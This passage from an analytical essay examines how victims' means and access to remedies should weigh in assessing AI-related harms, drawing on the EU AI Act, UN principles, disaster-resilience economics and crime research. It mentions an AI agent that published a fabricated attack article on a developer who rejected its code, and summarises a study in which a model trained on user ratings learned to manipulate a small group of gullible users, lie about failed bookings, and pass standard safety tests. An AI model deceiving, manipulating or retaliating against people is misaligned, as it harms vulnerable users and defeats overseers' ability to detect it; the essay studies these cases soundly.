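The UN discusses personal obstacles at length, but mostly outside its severity test. Its commentary on Principle 26, which concerns courts, lists high costs, difficulty in finding a lawyer, and the often very unequal money, information and expertise of victims and companies. Its commentary on Principle 31, about complaint procedures outside the courts, mentions language, literacy, distance and fear of reprisal. These principles are guidance for states and complaint bodies on what to fix, not instructions for companies to rate a harm as more severe because its victims are poor. But the severity test's phrase "any limits" on restoring people is broad enough to include an unaffordable lawyer, and that seems the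 most natural reading.

The three obstacles interact, which a little algebra makes clearer. Let *L* be the loss before any remedy, *r* the share of it that a remedy could repair, *c* a number that is 1 if the law provides a claim and 0 if it does not, and *u* the chance that this victim can use the claim successfully. The loss that we should expect to remain is

*L* × (1 − *r* × *c* × *u*)

Suppose, for illustration, that a false accusation costs its target $10,000 and a remedy could repair 80% of that. A target with a good lawyer and a 75% chance of success has an expected remaining loss of $4,000. For a target without one, whose chance is 10%, it is $9,200. If the harm is beyond repair or the law provides no claim, both targets bear the full $10,000 loss. A victim's ability to pursue a remedy therefore matters most when the harm is repairable and the law provides generous relief. A new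 legal claim that is expensive to use can widen the gap between rich and poor victims, even though it leaves nobody worse off. An assessor who checked only whether a claim existed would record the same improvement for both.

### Article 7 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI and classes others as high-risk. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act include sifting job applications, scoring people's credit and deciding who is eligible for welfare.

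*Article 7* of the European Union's AI Act governs changes to that list. The European Commission may add a use if it falls within an area already in Annex III and poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights at least equal to that of the uses already there. Article 7(2) gives eleven criteria for judging the risk. Seven concern the system and its general effects: its purpose, how widely people use it, its data, its autonomy, the harm it has already caused, the possible extent of further harm, and its benefits. The other four bear more directly on the position of the people affected:

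- Dependence, in point (g): how far people depend on the outcome, particularly because they cannot reasonably opt out.
- Power and vulnerability, in point (h): whether there is an imbalance of power, or people are in a vulnerable position in relation to the organisation that uses the system. The reasons may include status, authority, knowledge, economic or social circumstances, or age.
- Reversibility, in point (i): how easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome with the technical means available.
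- Redress and prevention, in point (k): how far existing EU law provides effective redress, "with the exclusion of claims for damages", and effective ways to prevent the risk or make it much smaller.

Point (h) is unusually explicit that a lack of money can count as a vulnerability. But it covers only vulnerability in relation to the "deployer", and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone who uses AI for a personal, non-professional activity. The anonymous operator in the Shambaugh case might well fall outside that definition. The criterion is much better suited to cases where the deployer is a bank, an employer or a government agency than to cases involving a stranger on the internet.

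Point (i) leaves the Commission little room to grade outcomes by how easily they can be reversed. The Commission may not treat an outcome as easily reversible if it has an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights, and a use qualifies for the list only if it threatens one of those three things. Almost any outcome serious enough to matter therefore counts as hard to reverse. This stops a company from arguing that it can always correct an error later, but it also makes the criterion nearly useless for telling one serious use from another.

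The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, left the eleven criteria unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### A wrongful benefits decision

Annex III already includes systems that decide on welfare eligibility. But the Commission has to consider the same criteria before it removes a use. Suppose it is thinking of removing this one, and an official applies the criteria to a typical error.

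Suppose a system wrongly flags two claims as fraudulent, and the agency stops paying each claimant €900 a month. Five months later a tribunal reverses both decisions, and the agency pays each claimant the €4,500 it owes. One claimant lived on savings in the meantime, but the other missed her rent and lost her flat in the third month.

Both claimants are highly dependent, since neither can take the claim to a competing agency. The claimant without savings also depends on the money for her home. Point (g) can cover this too, because it gives the lack of an opt-out as a leading example of dependence, not the only one.

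The imbalance of power is large because the agency holds the file, knows the rules and makes the decision. Many of the people it decides about have low incomes, a factor that is explicitly listed in point (h).

The error is easier to reverse for the claimant who had savings. The €4,500 more or less restores that claimant's position, but it does not get the other her flat back. The official never has to compare them, though, because wrongly taking away someone's means of support very probably affects a fundamental right, so the official has to treat the error as hard to reverse in both cases.

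The tribunal probably counts for little because point (k) refers only to EU law. Member states largely run their own welfare systems, so the right of appeal is likely to come from national law. A lawsuit over the cost of the eviction would not count either, because point (k) excludes claims for damages. A plausible reason for the exclusion is that damages arrive after the harm and cost money to pursue. The official could also ask whether the remaining redress is "effective" if claimants cannot afford to use it. The word "effective" is the strongest basis in Article 7 for considering a victim's capacity to respond.

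The system may also have advantages, such as faster payments to everyone whose claim it handles correctly, and point (j) requires the official to consider them. The case for keeping welfare decisions on the list is still strong, largely because people who apply for welfare tend to be poor and have no alternative.

The two claimants' different outcomes had almost no effect on that result. This is appropriate because the Commission is classifying a use, not choosing between victims. An agency with a backlog of appeals faces a different decision. It would need to know which claimant is about to be evicted, and a list of high-risk uses cannot provide that information.

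### Exploitation, platforms and HUDERIA

The AI Act also refers to people's circumstances in Article 5(1)(b), which prohibits AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that pressed ruinous loans on people already in debt might be covered. The ban would not apply to a false article about a poor person, because the article does not work by changing the victim's behaviour. Poverty matters in this ban because it can make manipulation more likely to succeed, and the victim's chance of a remedy plays no part. The 2026 amendment added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, which applies whatever the victim's circumstances.

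The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, taking severity and probability into account. Its preamble suggests that, to judge how significant a risk is, they could consider whether the harm may affect many people, whether it may be irreversible, and how difficult it would be to remedy the harm and restore the earlier situation. This is close to the UN's test, but it is only a suggestion and does not specify whose difficulty counts. Platforms also provide much of their users' recourse themselves. If a platform takes weeks to answer a complaint about a false accusation, the harm becomes harder to remedy, and a platform assessing this honestly would have to count its own delay.

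The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a voluntary method called *HUDERIA* for assessing what AI systems may do to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors consider a harm's scale, scope, probability and reversibility. The Council's *HUDERIA Model* (2025) helps them with questions about an AI system's setting, design and use, along with examples.

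Several questions concern the victim's position. Under the model, vulnerability can come from economic, social or institutional conditions, and the example given is a tool that social workers use to decide who receives benefits. The model singles out children partly because of their limited ability to seek redress. That is the plainest statement in any of these texts that a victim's own capacity to respond affects risk, but it covers only children. The Council also warns that people may be less able to understand a system's outputs, challenge them or seek redress when the system is hard to explain, which is an obstacle the developer can create or remove.

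The Council is not always so careful in its examples. To illustrate short-term effects, it describes a chatbot that a city housing office uses to answer tenants' questions about rent arrears and eviction notices. Most wrong answers would be forgotten in a week, but one that caused a tenant to miss the deadline to contest an eviction could affect her for years, especially if she had no savings to rent somewhere else.

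The table shows which obstacles to a remedy each text covers.

| Text | The harm cannot be undone | The law provides no claim | The victim cannot use the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Guiding Principles | Yes | Yes, as one of "any limits" | Probably, on the same wording |
| AI Act, Article 7(2) | Yes, in point (i) | Yes, in point (k), for EU law and without damages | Indirectly, through points (g) and (h) and the word "effective" |
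| AI Act, ban on exploiting vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Digital Services Act, preamble | Yes | Not stated, but "difficult to remedy" could include it | Not stated, but the same words could include it |
| HUDERIA | Yes, as reversibility | Partly, where opacity prevents a challenge | Explicitly for children |

### Lists without weights

None of these texts specifies how much each factor should count. Suppose an assessor scores two uses of AI from 1 to 3 on reach and on irreversibility. The first affects many people briefly, so it scores 3 on reach and 1 on irreversibility. The second affects a few people permanently, so it scores 1 and 3. With equal weights, they tie at 4. Doubling the weight of reach puts the first ahead by 7 to 5, and doubling the weight of irreversibility instead reverses the result. The assessor could justify either ranking under Article 7 or HUDERIA.

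Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, argue that without clear criteria for measuring risks to rights, most of the digital risk assessments the EU requires are "meaningless". Assessors use words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude", which are synonyms for severity and do not help measure it. Malgieri and Santos propose that assessors rate more concrete parameters as low, medium or high. Some are legal, such as how long an infringement lasts and whether it is reversible. Others concern how serious the affected person, their group and society consider it to be. The rest concern practical effects on people's lives, including their money and well-being, which could easily depend on a victim's means.

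But Malgieri and Santos do not supply weights either. They think the factors are interconnected, and that a person has to assess the circumstances as a whole rather than calculate severity mechanically. The need for such judgement is also the best defence of the EU's open lists, because legislators could not foresee every use of AI and a fixed formula would be wrong in cases they had not imagined. Teichmann observes that the AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy. Developers have to make some of the value judgements themselves, while regulators and standards bodies work out metrics and acceptable levels over time.

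The strength of this defence depends on who makes the assessment. Under Article 7, the decision belongs to a public body, the Commission, which compares a proposed use with those already on the list. The weights given to the criteria matter only when the proposed use is worse than a listed one in some respects and better in others. A platform that assesses its own service under the Digital Services Act has more freedom and a financial interest in the result. If recourse is one factor among many and has no minimum weight, the platform can mention it but give it almost no weight.

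Human judgement does have an advantage over a formula when criteria overlap. In the benefits example, the claimants' poverty could count under point (f) because the system disproportionately affects a particular group, under point (g) because they depend on the payments, and under point (h) because of their economic circumstances. A formula that added up the criteria would count one fact three times. An attentive official could notice the overlap and allow for it, but nobody else could check that she had done so unless she wrote down how she used each criterion.

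## How the capacity to recover changes the size of a loss

A victim's resources affect how much she loses, which is the least controversial reason to consider them. An assessor can account for this without giving anyone's suffering extra moral weight.

### Two simple models

Suppose a fabricated article lowers its target's well-being by 10 points, and her well-being then returns to normal in a straight line. On a graph, the loss is a triangle. Its height is the depth of the initial drop and its base is the time she takes to recover, so

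loss = depth × recovery time / 2

If she recovers in 4 days, she loses 10 × 4 / 2 = 20 point-days. If she takes 60 days, she loses 300. An assessor who scored both cases on the day of publication would give them the same score, although the second loss is 15 times the first.

Recovery may not start straight away. If the target stays 10 points down while she waits for a platform to remove the article, each day of waiting adds 10 to her loss. A 10-day wait before a 4-day recovery raises the loss from 20 to 120. If she never fully recovers, the loss keeps growing for the rest of her life.

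For thefts and frauds, we need a way to convert money into well-being. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people who already have more. A common version is that well-being rises with the logarithm of yearly spending, which means that losing a given share of one's spending is equally bad for everyone. Take a $1,000 fraud:

- A victim who spends $15,000 a year loses ln(15,000) − ln(14,000), or about 0.069.
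- A victim who spends $60,000 a year loses ln(60,000) − ln(59,000), or about 0.017.

The poorer victim loses about four times as much well-being. The fraudster would have to take $4,000 from the richer victim to do the same damage.

The factor of four depends on how quickly the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Economists measure this with the elasticity of marginal utility, which is 1 in the logarithmic model. For small losses, the factor is the ratio of the two victims' spending raised to the power of the elasticity. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which guides British officials in comparing present and future benefits, uses an elasticity of 1 but also lists estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Those would raise the factor from 4 to about 6 or 8. HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* still used a value of 1 in 2026. The Treasury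 uses the elasticity to discount benefits to future people, who will probably be richer, so its choice is only indirect evidence about fraud victims. But the logarithmic model looks like a cautious choice, since both of the other estimates would give a larger factor.

Savings matter separately from income. The calculation above spreads the loss over a whole year, and someone without savings may not be able to do that. A person who spends $15,000 a year has $1,250 for each month, so if she can't borrow, a $1,000 fraud leaves her $250 for this one. In the logarithmic model, that nearly doubles her loss, to about eight times that of the richer victim who spreads it over the year. The richer victim gains much less from spreading the loss. A single month on $4,000 instead of $5,000 costs only about 11% more well-being. (The model breaks down for extreme losses, because it makes a month of spending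 nothing infinitely bad. In practice people skip a bill or eat at a relative's house.)

### Why dollar thresholds favour the wealthy

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a $1 billion threshold. Suppose one fraud takes $4,000 from each of 250,000 people who spend $60,000 a year, and another takes $1,000 from each of 250,000 people who spend $15,000. Every victim loses a fifteenth of a year's spending, so in the logarithmic model all 500,000 lose the same amount of well-being. Only the first fraud reaches the threshold, because it takes $1 billion in total and the second takes $250 million.

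This bias arises even unintentionally, because poor people's losses are small in dollars. *Unbreakable*, a World Bank report on natural disasters (Hallegatte, Vogt-Schilb and colleagues, 2017), points out that a flood can be disastrous for people who own almost nothing and barely affect a country's total wealth. It compares two hypothetical flood defences that cost about the same. One would prevent $10 million of damage a year in a wealthy neighbourhood of the capital, and the other $5 million a year in poorer parts of a smaller city. An analyst who counted only dollars would choose the first, although the second might do more for people's well-being.

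OpenAI's threshold in deaths doesn't have this bias, and thresholds in deaths and in dollars can single out harms in quite different places. According to the European Commission's *Methodology* for the INFORM Risk Index, which scores countries on their risk of humanitarian crisis, disasters kill, injure and displace people mainly in developing countries, while the economic costs fall mainly on industrialised ones. But frauds and false accusations rarely kill dozens of people, so whether those harms meet a threshold depends mostly on the dollar figure.

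The bias is largest when a harm costs everyone a similar amount of money, as when fraudsters charge everyone the same fake fee. If they instead took the same share of each victim's spending, every victim would lose the same amount of welfare under the logarithmic model. With an elasticity of 1.5, the poorer victims would still lose about twice as much welfare.

Dollar losses are easier to record than victims' means, so they are a reasonable first signal of severity. But two frauds with the same total loss aren't necessarily equally severe.

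### How disaster researchers count recovery

Disaster researchers have dealt with this problem for years, and their methods come close to what an assessor of AI harms would need. Hallegatte and colleagues start with the usual estimate of expected damage:

asset losses = hazard × exposure × asset vulnerability

Hazard is the probability of the event, exposure is the population and property in its path, and asset vulnerability is the share of value that the event destroys. They then estimate how the damage reduces people's incomes, and how far savings, money from relatives and government aid protect their spending. Finally, they convert lost spending into lost well-being, with a dollar counting for more when a poor person loses it. They express the result as the drop in national spending that would be equally bad if everybody shared it perfectly. Resilience is the ratio of the two totals:

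resilience = asset losses / well-being losses

At a resilience of 50%, $1 of damage is as bad as a $2 drop in spending. Across 117 countries, Hallegatte and colleagues found an average resilience of 62%, from 25% in Guatemala to 81% in Denmark. Asset losses of $327 billion a year were as bad as a $520 billion drop in spending. The poorest fifth of each country's people suffered 11% of the asset losses but 47% of the well-being losses. Those shares imply that a dollar lost by someone in the poorest fifth reduced well-being about seven times as much as a dollar lost by someone else.

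Middelanis, Jafino and colleagues updated the estimates for 132 countries in *Global Socio-economic Resilience to Natural Disasters* (2025). They found that $1 of asset losses was as bad as a $2 drop in spending. In their estimates, the poorest fifth bore 9% of asset losses and 33% of well-being losses, so each dollar they lost reduced well-being about five times as much as a dollar lost by everyone else, compared with seven times in the earlier estimates. The two sets of figures are fairly close, but they share an author and a general approach, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

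Measuring losses in well-being instead of damage can change which policy looks better. Hallegatte and colleagues compared two ways to reduce the share of people exposed to disasters by 5%. Protecting only the poorest fifth would prevent $7 billion of damage a year but save well-being worth $40 billion. Protecting only the richer four-fifths would prevent $19 billion of damage and save well-being worth $22 billion.

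Part of this result follows from Hallegatte and colleagues' assumption that losing a dollar is worse for a poor person, so the sevenfold difference can't count as evidence for that assumption. They do estimate how large the effect becomes with realistic incomes, savings and aid. Their measure leaves out deaths, injuries and psychological effects, so it fits fraud much better than a sexual deepfake, where most of the harm may be distress and humiliation.

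The INFORM Risk Index uses a different formula. It scores each country from 0 to 10 on three dimensions and multiplies their cube roots:

risk = (hazard and exposure)^⅓ × vulnerability^⅓ × (lack of coping capacity)^⅓

Vulnerability covers the situation of individuals and households, such as poverty and poor health, while lack of coping capacity covers institutions and infrastructure, such as disaster planning and access to health care. This distinction is close to the one between a victim's own capacity to recover and her recourse. The Philippines scored 5.3 in the 2026 edition, which placed it 46th of 191 countries and in the "medium" risk class, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026).

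Keeping the dimensions separate shows changes that a single score would hide. The European Commission's *Results and data* reports that countries' coping capacity improved between 2016 and 2025, but that increases in exposure and vulnerability outweighed the improvement. The *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index* (Lagüera González and Smallenbroek, 2024), by two statisticians at the Commission's research centre, checked the 74 indicators behind the index. It found that the index's scores and risk classes were robust to different weights and formulas, but warned that indicators that almost always move together may count the same thing twice.

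INFORM's formula multiplies its terms, so a country that scores zero for lack of coping capacity has no risk. If an assessor applied the formula to individual victims, a celebrity with excellent lawyers, savings and friends would suffer no harm from a sexual deepfake, which is plainly wrong. Under the resilience ratio, resources can limit a loss but not eliminate it, because $1 of damage still counts as a $1 loss even at 100% resilience.

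The two formulas also differ in how much capacity matters. If a country scores 6 on all three INFORM dimensions, its overall score is 6, and halving its lack of coping capacity lowers that only to about 4.8. In *Unbreakable*, doubling a country's resilience halves its well-being losses. INFORM's cube roots don't change the order of the countries, so they are fine for ranking. But a score of 6 doesn't mean twice the harm of a score of 3, so the ratio in *Unbreakable* is better for estimating the size of a loss.

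### Who recovers

Some evidence comes from studies of households after real disasters. Hallegatte and colleagues cite one on the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85, which found that most households with few assets took a decade to rebuild their herds. In later Ethiopian droughts, farmers in a public safety-net programme cut their consumption by 25% less than other rural farmers did. If the two groups were otherwise similar, a modest but reliable outside income made a considerable difference. Some households never return to their starting point on the triangle, because they have no other option than to take children out of school or stop paying for health care.

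Help can also go to the people who need it least. After floods and landslides in Nepal in 2011, only 6% of the very poor sought government support, compared with almost 90% of the well-off. An assessor could not have relied on public aid to even out the losses there.

Middelanis and colleagues estimate that people in low-income countries take 56% longer to recover than people in high-income countries, and lose 67% more well-being for each dollar of damage. But income itself seems to explain little of this. Countries with 10% higher GDP per person had resilience about 0.9 percentage points higher, which they attribute to things that tend to come with income, such as formal jobs, access to banking and social protection. If the same is true of individuals, a freelancer with a good income but no savings or insurance might recover more slowly than a lower-paid employee who has both. Comparisons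 between countries can't establish that, but they suggest that considering income alone would miss much of what helps people recover.

They also found that a country's resilience was uncorrelated with its exposure or vulnerability to natural hazards. So an assessor can't judge how well someone would recover from a harm by how likely she is to suffer it.

GFDRR, a disaster-risk programme at the World Bank, estimated that stronger, faster and more inclusive recovery from disasters would cut well-being losses by an average of 59% in a group of small island states. The figure combines all three improvements, so we can't tell from it how much speed alone would achieve.

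*How people are harmed online*, commissioned by Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, draws on interviews with 55 adults about fraud, abuse, leaked intimate images and other online experiences. Of the adults interviewed, 46 reported significant harm, while the other nine had come across similar things and felt unharmed. The researchers mapped what had made harm more likely in each case, and included mental health and social support among the relevant circumstances. They found that these factors usually worked together and that none raised the risk in every case.

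This supports the idea that the same content affects people differently, but it isn't enough to estimate how much difference social support makes. The researchers chose the numbers of harmed and unharmed people in advance, and in a group of nine, one person is 11% of the total. They also recruited most participants for harm within the previous six months, which helped people remember details but meant the study could not have followed a two-year recovery. The model Ofcom was testing explains why harm occurs, not how long it lasts.

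I think money helps people recover most when the loss is financial. Savings, insurance and a steady job plausibly shorten recovery from a fraud, as they do after a flood. They probably help the target of a sexual deepfake less, and friends, good mental health and quick removal of the deepfake may matter more. But we can't derive the recovery-time model's figures of 4 days and 60 days from the disaster research or Ofcom's interviews. To estimate them, researchers would have to follow people who suffered similar frauds or attacks and compare how long those with different savings and support took to recover.

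### The choice of baseline

An assessor measures a loss by comparing the victim's position with a baseline. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) make this baseline explicit. By their definition, an event harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility (a number for how good the outcome is for that person) is below a "default" utility, which can depend on the context. They consider it an advantage that people can disagree about the default, because many disputes over whether something was a harm are really about which default to use.

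Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, extended the definition to amounts. In the simplest case, with one alternative to the event,

harm = max(0, min(*d*, *u′*) − *u*)

where *u* is the utility of what happened, *u′* is the utility of what would have happened otherwise, and *d* is the default.

The choice of the default, *d*, can change who counts as harmed. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Shambaugh would have been at 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 without the agent's article, and that the article lowered him to 75. Our bookkeeper, already worried about finding a job, would have been at 50, and a similar article lowered her to 30. With ordinary help, such as some savings and a friend who knows how to get a correction, she would have fallen only to 45.

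| Default | Harm to Shambaugh | Harm to the bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| A decent life for an ordinary person (70) | 0 | 20 |
| The victim's own position without the attack (80 or 50) | 5 | 20 |
| A victim of such an attack who has ordinary help (45) | 0 | 15 |

If the default is a decent ordinary life, the article doesn't harm Shambaugh, because he is still above 70. This is a strange way to measure harm, though it might be a sensible rule for deciding who should receive aid. The formula does at least count only what the attack took from the bookkeeper, so it doesn't attribute to the article the 20 points by which she was already below the ordinary level.

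Comparing her outcome with how she would have fared after the attack with ordinary help leaves out the 5 points she would have lost even with that help. She lost the other 15 because she didn't have it. A platform might want that number when deciding what support to offer, but it is only part of the harm the attack caused, and adding it to the full 20 would count the same points twice.

The best default baseline for severity is therefore the position that particular victim would have been in without the attack. Of the three baselines, only this one captures both Shambaugh's small loss and the bookkeeper's full loss. Red teams can still assume a typical victim with ordinary help, as long as they state that assumption.

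Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, object to default utilities altogether, arguing that an action can cause someone to end up below the default without being what we would intuitively call a harm. They instead compare what someone did with a default action, but then people have to agree on that action. Beckers and colleagues discuss a treatment that cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die of their disease. If the default is no treatment, this treatment harms no one. On Beckers and colleagues' own account, it harms 16% of patients, because another treatment would have saved them.

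Similarly, a moderator who ignores the bookkeeper's complaint has harmed her if the platform's default is to answer within a day, but not if its default is to do nothing. To count the harm that delay causes, assessors would need to decide what a platform ordinarily owes its users.

When adding up harm across people, Beckers and colleagues also suggest a penalty for policies that harm an identifiable group much more than the population as a whole. For example, many people would feel differently about a policy that harmed 1,000 people at random than about one that harmed 1,000 poor African Americans. But each person's loss would be the same size in both cases, so the penalty is more like a priority weight than a correction to the loss.

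### People who cope well

If severity depends on recovery, people who cope well count as less harmed. For example, two women might find sexual deepfakes of themselves online. One gets support from close friends, sees a therapist and recovers within a week, while the other takes four months. It can seem insulting to give the first woman's case a lower score, as if her efforts had made what someone did to her more acceptable.

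The size of a loss is separate from how wrong the act was. Both perpetrators did the same thing, so a platform could ban both accounts for the same length of time. But if it has only one support worker available this week, it has a good reason to send her to the woman who is still struggling. The platform can use a severity score to help decide who gets support first without letting the score determine the length of the bans.

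Assessors should also count the effort and losses that recovery involves. Shambaugh recovered quickly, but he spent hours on his reply. Suppose a victim gets over an attack in 4 days, for a loss of 20 points, but only because she pays a lawyer and takes unpaid leave, which add the equivalent of another 80. Her total loss is 100 points. That is still much less than the 300 points lost by someone who takes 60 days to recover, but it is five times the loss from recovery time alone. When a bank refunds a fraud victim or a sister lends her the rent money, the victim loses less, but part of the loss moves to the bank or the sister. An assessor measuring total harm has to include their losses too.

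The objection is stronger when someone appears to cope because she has got used to being badly treated. Beckers and colleagues give an example of how this can happen. A patient can take a medicine that keeps him stable but doesn't cure him (utility 0.5), or have surgery that cures him completely (utility 1) but has a small chance *p* of killing him (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medicine does 0.5 of harm and the expected harm of surgery is only *p*. But if he has taken the medicine for years and got used to it, they think 0.5 is a reasonable default. The medicine then does no harm, and the expected harm of surgery is 0.5*p*. The better choice has changed from surgery to medicine, even though his condition is the same.

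That would be a bad way to assess abuse, though it may be fine for a patient who is content with his treatment. Suppose a woman would be at 50 if the harassment stopped, but after years of it she is at 40 and expects nothing better. Another month of harassment that keeps her at 40 does no harm if the default is 40, but 10 points of harm if the default is 50. An assessor who used the lower default would find that the longer someone had suffered abuse, the less each new attack mattered. Ofcom's interviews suggest the opposite, since the most severe harm seemed to come from exposure that built up over time.

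People seem to adjust the default they compare outcomes with. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments in which people made different choices about the same possible payoffs depending on whether researchers had described the setting as low or high value. They suggest that people may have lowered their default in the low-value setting, though a change in how people valued the money itself could also explain the result. If victims of repeated abuse also lower their default, they will understate their losses when they report them.

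Assessors should be careful about inferring recovery from how calm someone seems. A woman who has deleted her accounts and stopped applying for jobs under her own name may report little distress. But she hasn't recovered by the UN's test, which requires people to have returned to a situation at least equivalent to their earlier one.

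## How lack of recourse attracts abuse and hides it

A victim's resources also matter when estimating *p* in the formula *p* × *L* × *w*. A lack of recourse can attract abuse and hide it from assessors who rely on complaints or news reports.

### Why offenders choose people who can't complain

In crime surveys, most people report no crimes over a year and a few report several. Chance alone would produce some of this pattern. If 500 crimes fell at random on 1,000 people, about 607 would suffer none, 303 would suffer one, 76 would suffer two, and 14 would suffer three or more. In *Multiple Victimization*, the criminologist Richard Sparks (1981) reviewed surveys from several countries and found that they almost always recorded more people with no crimes, and more with several, than chance predicts. He thought the most likely explanation was that some people run a higher risk than others, often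 because of their social situation rather than anything inherent in them.

Sparks listed six things that can raise a person's risk:

- Precipitation: the victim provokes the offender.
- Facilitation: the victim neglects ordinary precautions, for instance by leaving valuables in an unlocked car.
- Vulnerability: the victim is less able than most people to prevent the crime, perhaps because of frailty or inexperience. (This is narrower than the usual meaning.)
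- Opportunity: the crime is possible at all. Nobody can steal a car from someone who doesn't own one.
- Attractiveness: the offender has more to gain from this victim than from others.
- Impunity: the offender is likely to get away with it.

Of the factors Sparks describes, impunity is the closest to a lack of recourse. He wrote that offenders select some people because they believe these people have "limited access to the usual machinery of social control". His examples include people with criminal records and gay people, whom blackmailers expected to avoid the police. Such victims may be strong and careful, so impunity is separate from what Sparks calls vulnerability. But he offered no data on impunity and presented the blackmail example only as hearsay.

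The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that offenders weigh what they gain against the chance and size of the punishment. By this reasoning, a thief may prefer a poorer target who is less likely to report him. Suppose he pays a $10,000 penalty whenever a victim reports him. One target has $1,000 to steal and a 5% chance of reporting, so he expects to make 1,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = $500. Another has $3,000 and a 40% chance of reporting, so he expects to lose $1,000 and chooses the poorer target instead. If the richer target had $6,000, he would expect to make $2,000 from her and would choose her.

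Some offenders do seem to seek out victims who lack recourse. In *Walking ATMs*, Caraballo and Topalli interviewed 25 active street offenders in a city in the south-eastern United States and found that some deliberately targeted undocumented immigrants. However, a different paper, *Walking ATMs and the immigration spillover effect* (2015), gives two reasons why robbers might prefer these victims: they rely on cash, and they are reluctant to go to the police, which gives the robber impunity. Since either could explain a high robbery rate, the rate doesn't show how much impunity matters.

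A change in American immigration enforcement provides a better test. Under Secure Communities, a programme introduced county by county from 2008, the immigration authorities received the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail. *Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) compared Hispanic people in counties that had adopted the programme with those in counties that had not yet. It used the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police.

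Before the programme, Hispanic victims reported 33% of the crimes against them. That share fell by 9 percentage points, while the share of Hispanic people who suffered a crime in a given month rose by 16%. Gonçalves and colleagues estimate that the programme led to 1.3 million extra crimes against Hispanic people in two years. The number of crimes that victims reported did not change detectably, so police records alone would not have shown the increase.

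Police records from 75 cities showed that the Hispanic share of people arrested fell. It should have risen if the programme, which also hurt Hispanic people's employment, had driven more of them to crime through poverty. Crime also rose most in the groups of counties where reporting fell most. Non-Hispanic people as a whole suffered no more crime than before, but those in heavily Hispanic areas did. This would make sense if offenders targeted neighbourhoods or couldn't tell which residents wouldn't report crimes.

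The 2026 version of *Community Engagement and Public Safety* estimates that a 10% fall in reporting raises offending by 7.9%. Recorded crime would then drop by about 3% (0.9 × 1.079 ≈ 0.97) while actual crime rose by almost 8%, so a police chief could wrongly conclude that crime had fallen slightly.

I think this is good evidence that impunity attracts crime, but most of the extra crimes were against property, and the evidence may not apply to false accusations or deepfakes. Online attackers often don't know whether their target has a lawyer. The agent that attacked Shambaugh did research him, but apparently because he had rejected its code, so impunity probably had little to do with why it chose him.

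### A model that learned whom to manipulate

Training can produce a similar pattern in an AI system even if nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

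In one setting, users told the model about a personal problem, such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a minority, whom Williams and colleagues call "gameable", rewarded encouragement of the harmful behaviour. In the background descriptions, these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and the others were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. The result held when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

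When the model gave bad advice to someone who objected, the low rating trained it not to do so again with similar users, while gameable users rated bad advice highly. Sparks would probably have called these users vulnerable, since he thought inexperienced people were especially easy to deceive. But their approval also meant that training did not penalize the model for harming them.

The targeting was hard to detect. After training with 2% gameable users, the model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Ordinary sampling could easily miss the problem too, because a tester who picked 50 users at random from this population would have a 36% chance of meeting no gameable users (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36).

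Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the total, and it sometimes improved test scores without making the model less harmful. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in a booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead nudged users away from booking.

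The experiment by Williams and colleagues shows that a model can learn to single out a small group of users, but not how often this happens in products. They did not test real users, and they chose the 2% figure themselves. They cite a study from the same period by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human ratings learned to convince real people that wrong answers were right. That study supports the broader worry about training on approval, but not the claim that models learn to target particular users, because a model usually has no information about the person rating it.

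### Who reports a harm

Suppose two groups each suffer 1,000 incidents in a year, and the first reports 40% of them while the second reports 5%. The records will show 400 incidents for the first group and 50 for the second. An assessor who trusts the records will conclude that the harm is eight times as common in the first group, when it is equally common in both.

Trends in the records can also mislead. If a platform makes its complaint form easier to use, the second group's reporting rate might double to 10% while its incidents fall to 800. Recorded incidents would rise from 50 to 80, and the reform would seem to have made things worse.

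Reporting rates differ widely between groups. Comino, Mastrobuoni and Nicolò estimate in *Silence of the Innocents* that undocumented immigrants in the United States reported only 17% of crimes, and that reporting rose by close to 20 percentage points among people who applied for legal status under the 1986 amnesty. Using the US crime survey for 2024, Tapp and Coen (2025) found in *Criminal Victimization, 2024* that the police learned of 22% of violent crimes against people aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% of those against people aged 65 or older.

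Income is less simple, as these figures from Tapp and Coen show:

| Household income | Violent crimes per 1,000 people, 2024 | Share reported to police, 2023 | Share reported to police, 2024 |
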